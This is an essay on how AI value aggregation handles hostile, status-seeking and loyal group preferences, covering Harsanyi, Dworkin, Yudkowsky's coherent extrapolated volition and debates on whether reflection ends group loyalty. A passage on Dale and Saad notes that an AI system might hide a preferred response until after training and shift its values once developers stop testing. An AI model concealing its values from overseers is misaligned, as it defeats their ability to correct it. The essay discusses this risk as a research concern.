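When two groups are hostile to each other, filtering out their hostile preferences can violate the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome everyone prefers is better. Suppose A and B each have 50 units, and each group gains one point for every unit it has and loses 1.5 points for every unit the other has. Each group scores 50 − 75 = −25. If someone destroyed all 100 units, both would score 0, so both prefer to lose everything. A system that filtered out the hostile preferences would save the units against everyone's wishes.

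Chang argues that a theory of fairness can avoid the conflict by giving the Pareto principle priority, so that the filter applies only when people disagree. In this case, his rule would allow the groups to ruin each other. He assumes the Pareto principle for the sake of argument and doesn't defend it for every case. This case gives a good reason to limit it, because unanimity normally deserves respect when everyone gets something they want, and here each group gets only the other's ruin.

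### Pride, envy and status

Russell's inclusion of pride and envy makes the filter much wider. Both involve comparison, and wanting to be ahead of someone can have the same effect as wanting them to lose. Suppose A cares about its own share and also gets half a point for each unit of its lead over B:

u_A = w_A + 0.5·(w_A − w_B) = 1.5·w_A − 0.5·w_B.

A still loses half a point for each unit B has, even though it is no longer hostile to B. If only A cares about its lead, maximizing the sum means giving A everything. If B cares equally about the comparison, the two status terms cancel, because one group's lead is the other's deficit. Status is zero-sum in this sense, so an AI system that made both groups richer could not put both ahead.

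Deleting only the negative term would leave A's utility at 1.5·w_A, so A would still count for more than B. With diminishing returns, the best split would be about 69–31. The system has to remove the whole comparison to get back to 50–50.

It isn't clear that developers should do this. In his summary of *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) is more cautious than Russell's slides, writing of "perhaps down-weighting" envy because everyone wants positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than other people. An example is the grandest house in town. No machine can build that for everybody, so it makes some sense to give less weight to the wish for it.

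But people also compare themselves with others when they object to mistreatment. A Southbanker who has to sit at the back of the ferry may have a comfortable seat and still resent that Northbankers sit in front. Treating this as envy would dismiss a reasonable demand for equal standing. A better filter might ignore the wish to be above others and keep the wish not to be below them, since everyone can have equal standing at once. It would still have to tell these wishes apart in people at the bottom, who would want the gap closed either way. And if Dai is right that much of morality is a status game, filtering out all concern for status would also remove a large part of what people call their values.

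### Loyalty without hostility

Harsanyi's filter keeps preferences that come from ordinary loyalty. Chang notes that Harsanyi counted people's greater concern for family and friends among their personal preferences. But loyalty can distort a sum of preferences even when nobody wishes anyone harm.

Adding up people's preferences favours the larger or more tightly knit group, even when none of those preferences is hostile. Suppose each of the town's 55 Northbankers and 45 Southbankers values the welfare of every other member of her own group a tenth as much as her own. A Northbanker's welfare then counts 6.4 times in the sum, once through her own preferences and 0.1 times through those of each of the 54 other Northbankers. A Southbanker's counts 5.4 times. If the town has one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it equally, one from each group, the sum will always favour the Northbanker.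 If the system can divide the good, and returns diminish as before, each Northbanker gets about 1.4 times as much as each Southbanker. If Southbankers care only half as much about each other, their welfare counts 3.2 times, and each Northbanker gets four times as much as each Southbanker.

Dworkin's filter prevents this by counting each person's welfare only once. It also excludes a mother's concern for her child and a donor's concern for strangers, but the child's and the strangers' own welfare still counts, and people can still spend their own shares on others.

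That freedom brings back some of the problem. Suppose the town has 60 jobs for its 100 residents. Northbankers control 50 of them and Southbankers 10, and every employer hires from their own bank first. Then 50 of the 55 Northbankers find work, but only 10 of the 45 Southbankers do. If each employer had an AI assistant to help them choose, the assistants would produce this result without learning any hostile preferences. Filtering out malice would not change who gets hired. Dworkin's rule would not either, because each assistant serves one employer and no system adds up the town's preferences.

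## Coherent extrapolated volition and its treatment of enemies

Harsanyi's and Dworkin's filters require someone to decide in advance which preferences to ignore. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed leaving that decision to the people who have the preferences, as they would be under better conditions. The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, is an aim for an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future. It assumes that engineers can already make such an AI reliably pursue whatever aim they choose, which Yudkowsky considered the harder problem.

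### The diamond in the box

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. To extrapolate his volition, a helper works out what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

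Extrapolating Fred's wishes is easy here because the better-informed Fred differs from the real one by a single fact. Working out what Fred would want an advanced AI to do would be much harder if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. He would first need years of education, and his eventual views might depend on how that education went.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong as the extrapolation gets longer. Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, for example if Fred would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if nobody offered. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, at medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at long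 distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought people should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept the friend's decision, because they predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone else's good. He thought a far more capable machine needed different precautions, since it could kill someone simply by granting their foolish wish.

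### The definition, clause by clause

CEV applies the same idea to humankind. The AI would act on what people would wish if they "knew more", as in the diamond example, and "thought faster", which includes thinking better. For example, Fred might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a simpler way if he thought about it for another week.

The next condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", covers desires that a person has but would rather not have. In the chapter "Choosing the criteria for choosing" of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives the example of an alcoholic who wants a drink but also wants to stop wanting one.

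People must also have "grown up farther together". Without this clause, the AI might work out what each person would want after making all her decisions alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky wanted it to model how people would influence each other as they learned, partly because this is more realistic and partly because he thought social life helps make people nicer. For rival groups, that may depend on whether their members make friends before they become rivals, as the boys at Sherif's Middle Grove camp did. Yudkowsky allowed that people might judge some social influences not worth including, and Bostrom reads the clause as requiring suitable social interaction, though someone still has to specify what counts as suitable, at least at first.

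Two further clauses limit when the AI acts on the result. The first has it act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", meaning where it can predict people's wishes with some confidence. If those wishes depend on choices humanity has yet to make, it leaves the options open. The second has it act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", meaning where different people's wishes support each other.

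The last two clauses apply the method to itself. The AI checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it works out what his volition would choose. It can also rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

### How much agreement the AI needs

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60%. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could work. The weight of a wish is the percentage of people who have it, times its strength, times its clarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If 60% have a wish of strength 1 and clarity 0.5, its weight is 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. If 10% have an opposing wish of strength 4 and clarity 1, its weight is 10 × 4 × 1 = 40. Like the methods for averaging judgments, this needs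 a common scale for how strongly different people feel.

The 10% in this example can stop the majority but can't impose a plan of their own, because Yudkowsky thought countering an agreement should be easier than creating one. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer people into one, especially a narrowly defined one. In one of his examples, people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Ruling out one outcome leaves all the others available, so a mistake usually does less harm.

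This asymmetry would help protect a group from attack. Northbankers who wanted the AI to drive out the Southbankers would need very wide agreement, and the Southbankers' clear refusal would count heavily against them. The asymmetry gives less protection when one group wants to deny another a benefit. The Northbankers who oppose the Southbank clinic want to prevent one specific thing, and that kind of wish needs the least agreement. In the experiments described earlier, people seemed much readier to withhold benefits from another group than to attack it, so this kind of hostility may be more common. Bostrom saw a similar danger for animals and digital minds, which might go unprotected because of an "ungenerous blocking vote".

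A defender can answer that the AI counts wishes only after idealising them, and by then the Northbankers may have dropped their objection. The counting rules were also less firm than they look. Yudkowsky reports in the same essay that he changed his mind about their status after only two days. He had confused describing a good place to live with designing an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what people want to replace it with. He now placed the rules about agreement in the description, and they would belong in the first procedure only if they did not make that procedure too hard to change.

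His reason was that a procedure that requires compromise on everything also requires compromise on how to end that requirement. People in sufficiently strong agreement might therefore need the power to rewrite the procedure. But they could then also remove whatever had been protecting the people who disagreed.

### Fred, Steve and hatred

In a second story, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is an excuse. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that this hope would grow stronger over the years. When the AI works out what Fred would want if he hated less, it finds that he would reject the killing and be horrified that he had planned it. His volition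 at medium distance therefore does not include killing Steve.

Harsanyi's filter would have removed the same wish, but CEV removes it on Fred's authority. The page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives a milder case. Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, sincerely believing he does so out of goodness. If he could see all his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

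Yudkowsky also argued that hatred tends to cancel out between groups while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Suppose a town of 100 has 45 Northbankers who want Northbank to prosper and Southbank to suffer, 45 Southbankers who want the reverse, and ten people who wish both well. Each side then has 55 people who want it to prosper and 45 who want it to suffer, so the ten people's goodwill breaks the tie in favor of both.

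Hatred cancels out only if the two sides are about equal in size. With 60 Northbankers and 30 Southbankers, only 40 people want Southbank to prosper and 60 want it to suffer. A small group that most people dislike would have to rely on the strength of its own wish to be left alone, or on its enemies giving up their hatred when idealised.

The Fred case shows how they might give it up, but the case assumes that Fred already disowns his hatred. Another Fred might think killing Steve is his duty and be proud of hating him. If he wishes he were a better person, he may mean one with the courage to kill Steve. The clause about the people we wished we were would then strengthen his wish to kill. Dai's worry about status applies here too, because a man whose group admires cruelty to outsiders may well aspire to be crueler.

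Defenders of CEV have two replies. First, the proud Fred may be wrong about the facts or may never have heard a good argument against his view, so CEV's other clauses could still change his mind. Arbital itself, however, denies that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade every possible mind. Second, even if nothing changes Fred's mind, Steve's strong wish to live still counts, so the AI need not act on Fred's wish. This reply works well against one Fred but less well against a large majority of people like him. How many real people resemble the proud Fred is part of the question of whether human values would converge, which CEV's definition cannot settle.

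### Advice between enemies

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote the AI. He answered by imagining programmers who hold all of al-Qaeda's aims, including the destruction of Israel and the United States, but are skilled and careful enough to fear making a mistake. They want Islam to have a great future and worry that later Muslim scholars might look back on their AI in horror.

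One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing such an AI, so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. They could tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would ignore that. He would accept only general advice, and they would persuade him by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too. They would therefore tell him not to trust his present opinions and to use what he would think if he knew more and had grown up farther with the rest of humanity. They would like to tell him to include only Muslims, but he would never agree, so they would tell him to include everyone. Yudkowsky himself followed the advice he would give them.

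Bostrom makes a similar argument about a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would like a compromise such as letting girls attend school only up to ninth grade. But each believes that people would share his or her view if they were less biased and understood the world better. Both can therefore support CEV in the hope that their own view will prevail completely.

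At least one of them must be wrong about the result, so their agreement may not survive learning it. The later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same experimental method. It acknowledges that agreeing is easier before anyone has computed the answer. The comparison fits some believers better than others. Someone who thinks faith comes from divine grace has no reason to expect more knowledge and faster thinking to produce it, and so has less reason to accept the method.

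Yudkowsky did not claim his argument would persuade everyone. It leaves out people who want to rule the world and anyone who has never feared being wrong. He asked whether the remaining careful projects would still have something to fight over, and wrote that he didn't know.

### If other people are rotten

Many people will doubt that their enemies would improve much under any conditions. Yudkowsky answered that someone who calls the rest of humanity rotten must be comparing them with a better standard. That standard came from a human mind, and CEV is supposed to extrapolate it. When someone recoils from a horrible result she imagines, the AI is supposed to draw on the part of her that recoils.

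This shows that people have standards but may apply them only to their rivals. Yudkowsky took more seriously the harder case in which only 20% of humanity cares about being nice. The other 80% would be selfish enough not to choose a hell for themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to take away the influence of the nicer 20%.

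Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but refused to design the procedure to exclude it. He thought that programmers who adjust the procedure until they like the answer have taken over the world, though programmers can still decline to switch the system on. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first definition failed, the programmers could perhaps try others, with a rough limit of three attempts.

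Arbital expands this into a longer procedure. The AI first works out everyone's CEV, then the CEV of the project's contributors, who can accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again without those parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors reject the second result too, the system shuts down. The argument for the exclusion is that people who think it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when others disregard them. The weak point is the contributors' veto. If they all came from Northbank, they could block any outcome that was too kind to Southbank, although they could not write a crueller one.

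### One volition or billions

Yudkowsky rejected starting instead with an AI that serves each person's volition separately, although this would seem safer for anyone with many enemies. Such a system needs rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. The programmers would have to get those rules right the first time, since there would be no shared procedure for changing them. A collective procedure can decide to give everyone separate rights, but he saw no way for an individual system to become collective. He also thought that separate volitions could fail infants. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that the child should grow into an ordinary adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's wishes might turn the child into something else.

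A libertarian questioner was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce a minority, and wanted some rights that no vote could remove. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them. He expected that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated volitions would add a bill of rights to whatever came next, but he would not include one at the start.

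Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, thinks this is dangerous for individuals, because one person in a group of billions has almost no influence over which wishes about her the AI adopts. He suggests ignoring any preference about a person unless it shows concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it. This would remove the proud Fred's wish to kill Steve even if a majority shared it. Programmers would also have to write a moral rule into the system, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, and decide which preferences are about whom. The Northbankers, for example, could say that their holy day concerns God and the town, not the Southbankers, and that closing the shops would be good for the Southbankers anyway.

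### Whose volition to include

CEV's protections for minorities only help people whose volitions the AI includes. If Northbank built a system that extrapolated only Northbankers, they might agree strongly among themselves, and the Southbankers' refusal would have no effect. The Southbankers would then depend entirely on how much the idealised Northbankers cared about them.

Yudkowsky wanted to start with the volitions of everyone alive, giving the programmers no extra votes. Arbital argues against starting with a wider group. If animals deserve protection, people's extrapolated volitions should reflect that, whereas giving animals votes might introduce very strange preferences. The dead can't withdraw their support from the project, and they can be added later if the living would want it. Young children and isolated tribes can't withdraw support either, but Arbital includes them because it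 would be unkind to ignore people who will live in the resulting world, because their relatives might object, and because "everyone alive" is a simple line to agree on.

A reader replied on the same page that the line is not obvious. Others could propose counting every creature whose wishes the AI can extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, or each person in proportion to their present influence. Equal votes would also sharply reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are in the best position to build or block the AI, so they could provoke the fight they were meant to prevent. The reader expected defenders to answer that an advanced AI would create enough wealth for everyone. He thought this answer would satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but not the many who care about what the whole world is like.

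Bostrom agrees that CEV reduces, but does not remove, the motive to fight over the first such AI. A nation could gain by excluding others from the group whose volition is extrapolated, and could justify this by saying that they have evil preferences. He grants that nobody knows how much good and bad the average person contains, or how much this varies between groups. But leaving some people out would not guarantee a good result, and those most eager to exclude others may be unusually bad themselves.

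Bostrom also considers telling the AI to do what is morally right, regardless of what people would want. That would avoid having to choose whom to include and would keep the AI from acting on a cruel consensus. But philosophers still disagree about how to analyse moral rightness, and the right action might be terrible for humanity. If morality required only maximizing the balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might replace everyone with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

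### The order in which the AI idealises people

Suppose a Northbanker hates the Southbankers, wishes he didn't, and has never heard that some of them once burned down a Northbank school. If the AI removes his hatred first and then tells him about the fire, he may grieve and want the culprits put on trial. If it tells him first, he may decide his hatred is justified and stop wanting to lose it, so the AI would then have no reason to remove it. Both versions of him know the same facts and have become more the person he wished to be.

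Yudkowsky's partial answer was to have the AI check early on whether a person wants a given desire to count. The first order would then apply and the hatred would go. He also recognised that the process has to start with what people now consider wise, since they do not yet have any greater wisdom to start from. It would then work out what they would think after learning more, and repeat that step from the result. He accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable results, and he was content with any that made a good place to live.

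If one order produced no agreement, Yudkowsky would have let the AI try a second. To limit the programmers' influence, the AI would search only for coherence. But an order that left nearly everyone despising the same small group might also count as coherent. His conditions for the search include a Last Judge, who could reject such a result.

### When too little coheres

Bostrom argues that CEV would act on what people agree about, and would not blend their values like favourite dishes mixed into one stew, as critics sometimes object. People with different favourite dishes can still agree that food should not be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them. Yudkowsky likewise guessed that people would want something like emergency first aid for civilisation rather than a plan for their whole future. If people did not agree on even that much, humankind would not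 want anything in the required sense. The AI should then stop safely, because forcing an answer would mean acting on something other than what people want.

Stopping is a reasonable response to a disagreement over dishes, but in a conflict between enemies it can decide who wins. If the AI stays out of the dispute over the reservoir, the water goes to whichever bank controls the dam. Northbankers and Southbankers may also disagree about what counts as poison. Some Northbankers might say shops open on the holy day are poisoning the town, while Southbankers might say the same of a law that closes them.

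Arbital suggests a way to do more than nothing when people's wishes conflict. If two people want juice and a helper can bring only one kind, he should look for one they both like. Failing that, he can choose one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind, and perhaps flip a coin to decide whose favourite wins. By this standard, a definition of CEV that gave no way to help a large group would probably be a bad one. But a coin flip is fair only if both options are acceptable, and one Northbank option is that Southbank gets no clinic. The page also mentions having delegates bargain over such cases, where the threats each side can make become part of the problem.

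## Whether reflection or intelligence ends group loyalty

Under CEV, a Northbanker's objection to the Southbank clinic would count for nothing if he would drop it after learning more and thinking longer. Philosophers disagree about whether reflection would weaken his group loyalty enough for that. Some hold that anyone who reasons carefully will come to count outsiders equally. Others hold that a person could reason perfectly and stay just as loyal to his own side, or as hostile to the other. The dispute also matters for AI systems that don't extrapolate anybody's wishes, because some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become impartial on its own.

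### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) argued that people move towards impartiality because they have to give each other reasons. They usually begin by following their society's customs, and then they meet others who live differently. Singer retells a story from Herodotus in which Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks how much money would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. Darius then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what would persuade them to burn the bodies, and they cried out that he shouldn't mention anything so horrible. Singer thinks people often react to such differences at first by concluding, mistakenly, that everybody should follow local custom, but that sooner or later somebody will ask, as Socrates did, whether the custom has any rational basis.

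A reason offered to a whole society has to appeal to people other than the speaker, so "because it benefits me" fails. Singer extends this into the principle that an ethical decision gives equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. To apply it, a person imagines living each affected person's life in turn and asks which decision she would then prefer.

Singer's example is a choice between dinner with three friends and a visit to his father, who is ill in bed. If each friend's disappointment at his absence counts as 2 points and his own at missing the dinner counts as 3, the total is 9. If his father's distress at being left alone counts as 12, Singer should visit his father. A loyal son would do the same, so the example doesn't show how much the principle demands. Singer should also skip dinner for a stranger who was ill in bed and would be just as distressed, because the totals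 would be the same.

Loyal people could defend their loyalty with the principle that everyone should put their own group first. It names no particular group, so members of any group could accept it. Singer considers the similar principle that everyone should pursue their own interests, and his reply covers both. Someone may defend such a principle because everybody does better under it. For instance, parents look after their own children better than strangers would. Then the real standard is everybody's good, and loyalty is a means to it. Or someone may defend the principle as a moral truth that holds regardless of its effects on people. Singer finds such truths mysterious and unnecessary, since evolution among social animals that can reason already explains why ethics exists. If neither defence works, the principle expresses only a preference, which should count alongside everyone else's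 preferences and have no special authority.

He concludes that rational, social beings anywhere would tend towards impartiality, though the constraints on this tendency might be much stronger or weaker than in people.

A Northbanker could apply the same test to Singer. If there are no independent moral truths, then giving everyone equal weight may also be only a preference. Singer answers that this principle remains once people have to justify themselves to each other, but whether it does depends on whom they have to answer to. Northbankers would accept "it benefits Northbank" as a good reason. Singer also says that he is describing how a group might choose its morality together, which leaves open what is rational for any one person to do. If loyal preferences count alongside all the others, they still tilt the total towards the larger or more tightly knit group.

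The historical evidence is also mixed. Singer (2004) points out in *Outsiders* that thinkers in many times and places found it obvious that they owed more to people of their own race or religion, but that this no longer seems so obvious to ethicists. He infers that strong intuitions about special duties to fellow citizens are not a sufficient reason to accept those duties either. But something other than reasoning may have changed people's minds about race. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the decline of slavery partly to the Christian belief that God made all human beings. It adds that nobody really knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion.

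People can also accept impartiality in principle without practising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people find general principles of impartiality plausible but give impartiality much less weight in particular cases. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) reported that the overwhelming majority of his students had already reached at least the next-to-last stage of the circle's growth, but he acknowledged a gap between what they thought they ought to do and what they did. His students may be unusual, since many people in the 60-country survey seemed to think their favouritism was right.

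### Explaining loyalty by its origins

A second argument for impartiality starts with the origin of people's values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use this example, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. The premises of such an argument are that natural selection shaped a value and that natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it is morally true. If both are true, having the value is no evidence that it is correct.

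Group loyalty is an obvious value to question on reflection. If Choi and Bowles are right about parochial altruism, this loyalty spread because groups with many fighters won wars, and they would have won whether or not their members deserved special treatment.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) used this kind of argument to resolve a conflict that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not. Sidgwick found it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to promote everyone's good equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer decided in favour of impartiality. They argued that evolution can explain why people favour themselves and those close to them, but not why anyone believes that one individual's good matters no more than another's. The argument would therefore undermine partiality but not impartiality.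 The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has made a related claim, that values based on moral rules are less justified than values based on consequences.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replied that if an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Few beliefs have a plainer evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. Losing that belief would leave impartial people without guidance, because the principle that everyone's good matters equally can't be applied until someone says what is good for people, and the most obvious answer is that suffering is bad for them.

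De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated part of this and answered that if evolution explains every theory of what is good for people, none has an advantage over the others, and the debate can go on as before. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great and then learn that he brainwashed them all. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than resume the debate. He also notes that writers' opinions about which values evolution can explain tend to match the values they already held.

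Kahane's reply makes it hard to use evolution against loyalty alone. A further difficulty is that many loyal people make no claim that evolution could discredit. A Northbanker who thinks it is a moral fact that Northbank deserves more has a belief that might turn out to be baseless, but another may simply love her neighbours. Learning that evolution made her love them gives her no reason to stop, just as learning why sugar tastes sweet gives her no reason to dislike it.

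### An AI system that revises its values

An AI system might act on a debunking argument whether or not the argument is sound. Dale and Saad warn that a system trained to respond correctly to a few good debunking arguments, such as those against in-group favouritism, could generalise too far. It might drop one value because it came from tribal instincts, then drop everything else with the same origin, perhaps including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. The system would have followed the reasoning its developers rewarded, but the average person in the 60-country survey would regard the result as a disaster.

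Keeping the system ignorant of such arguments would probably fail. Their premises are scattered through its training data, and a capable system could reconstruct the arguments or find them on the internet. It might also notice that someone had removed the arguments and infer that they must be good. If it first encountered them after release, its values could shift when its developers were no longer testing it. Training it to respond to some debunking arguments is also risky, because a system that preferred a different response could hide this until after training, as a child with religious doubts may keep quiet until she leaves home. The system would also know that its own values came from people, who often shape each other's values in ways that have little to do with truth.

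Dale and Saad therefore think developers should err towards systems that revise their values too little. A wrong response to one argument could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power only to a group of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In a test, developers might show three versions of GPT-4 fabricated evidence that people believe early death is bad purely because of evolution, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. Under a unanimity rule, one vote against would block the killing.

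This safeguard relies on temporary inaction usually being safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that inaction isn't safe in combat or on a motorway. It may not be safe in group conflict either, because doing nothing can favour whichever side is ahead. Caution about revising values also harms outsiders, because a system that had learned Northbank's favouritism from its labelers would keep it for longer.

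### Intelligence without impartiality

The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that natural selection influenced all human values so heavily that they would match independent moral truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. She concludes that there are no such truths and that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values. One of her test cases is an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people. His values are coherent, he knows all the facts, and he makes no mistakes in reasoning, so nobody can show him that he is wrong by his own standards. If such a person is possible, reflection does not guarantee kindness. The case does not show how many real people resemble him, and ordinary hostility often comes with false beliefs and other values that conflict with it.

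Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim about minds in general, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at working out how to get what one wants. A Northbanker who became much better at this might only run a better campaign against the clinic. Like Street's case, the thesis concerns what is possible. It means we can't count on intelligence alone to end group loyalty, but it is compatible with Singer's claim about what is likely among beings who live together and have to justify themselves to each other.

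Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether the people around us might be in the same position as a misaligned AI. Yudkowsky has argued that an extremely powerful system with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless future, because small differences in values lead to huge differences in outcome when a system pursues those values to the limit. Carlsmith points out that this argument also applies to differences between people. For example, some of his friends would accept an eternity of the same perfect experience, a future that Yudkowsky has described as having lost its value.

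Carlsmith cites the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track through the city, where a passenger can take any of them, but then they split and end far apart. Similarly, religious people and utilitarians agree that one shouldn't steal from the poor, but they could want very different things from a future in which anything was possible.

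Loyalty is a more ordinary source of divergence, since many people want pleasure, status and success for themselves, their families and their communities. Carlsmith accepts that these wishes might fade on reflection, or that people might satisfy them and then turn to more impartial goals, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. He still expects that a great many people would create a far better future than a misaligned AI would, and he does not conclude that everyone else's values are alien. Someone who applied that view consistently would trust only their present self, since reading a book might change them.

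### A long walk from nearby starting points

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case against expecting agreement. They compare reflection to a walk. If two people start at the same spot and head in directions five degrees apart, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. People today have done very little moral reflection, so they may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

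The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Two people who set off in different directions will still end up together if both want to reach the only bridge. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that evolution produced wings more than once, from different starting points, because flight is useful. The real disagreement is whether moral reflection has any such common destination, which they consider in two parts.

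If there are objective moral truths, people might come to agree on them, but the truths could seem so strange that few would want to act on them. Someone who suspected that believing a moral truth would make her give up something she loves might choose not to find out whether it is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person buying a birthday present for his partner. He may well buy it even though he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he could no longer justify putting his partner first and would spend the money differently.

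If there are no objective moral truths, people have less reason to expect agreement. Reflection can remove contradictions and factual mistakes, but people must still decide which intuitions to keep, which arguments to accept and how far to move from their present views. A person may also refuse from the start to consider any conclusion that conflicts with her religion or her group's interests. Politicians do something similar when they choose advisers who share their outlook, and a Northbanker with a brilliant AI adviser could ask it only how to serve Northbank.

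Forethought's essay also questions two common reasons for optimism. People everywhere value health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them may end when people have plenty of both. Moral views have improved on issues such as slavery and civil rights, but often because the people who suffered protested and organised. Others adopted new views under pressure. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

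Greater wealth might help if people satisfied their own wants and gave away the rest. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion or so their fortunes could earn. Some wants, such as the wish to own more than a rival, also have no natural limit.

The essay is about whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. By that demanding standard, two utilitarians who disagreed about which kinds of brain feel the most pleasure would have failed to converge. The Southbankers only need the Northbankers to stop wanting them to do badly, and people could agree on that while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The long walk is therefore better evidence that people wouldn't agree completely than that they would stay hostile.

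### The psychological unity of humankind

Yudkowsky gives a biological reason to expect human values to stay relatively close together, which he calls the psychological unity of humankind. A complicated organ such as the eye depends on many genes working together. A new gene that helps only when the others are present can't spread far unless most of the population already has them, so members of a species end up with the same complicated parts. If this is true of the brain, people everywhere share the same basic equipment for emotion and moral judgment and differ mainly in smaller ways. Two people who used this equipment to improve their values might arrive at similar results.

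Having similar minds would help people resolve disagreements that come from ignorance or poor reasoning. But it may not help with loyalty, because the same instinct can favor different groups. Suppose everyone in a town divided by a river counts people on their own bank twice as much as people on the other. They share an instinct, but those on each bank will still want a scarce medicine to go to their own patients. For them to agree, reflection would have to weaken that instinct.

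Yudkowsky's later work with Soares is more guarded about how much agreement knowledge would bring. *Human Values Are Contingent* gives the example of leaded petrol, which legislators with very different politics agreed to restrict once it became clear that it was damaging children's brains. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such agreement on some questions and within some cultures, but they consider perfect overlap too much to hope for "even in the limit of perfect knowledge". They still expect a large majority of people to agree that humanity should survive.

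### The case for staying loyal

Defenders of group loyalty think that a person who reflected well would keep it, whereas all the arguments above treat its survival as a failure. In *Enlightened Tribalism*, Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024) argue that attention and generosity are scarce, so people have good reason to spend more of them on their own group, as they do with family and friends. They think belonging to a group gives people meaning and a sense of security and encourages virtues such as loyalty. They cite Aristotle, who thought that preferring foreigners to citizens was the mark of a tyrant. They also say that people can favour their own group without being hostile to others, and that groups can still cooperate when both would gain.

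This last point fits the experiments in which people readily helped their own side but seldom paid to harm the other. The argument is strongest for the closest relationships. A friend who would do no more for you than for any stranger is hardly a friend, and someone who thought carefully about friendship might value this partiality more. The same reasoning applies less clearly to a nation or an ethnic group, most of whose members will never meet.

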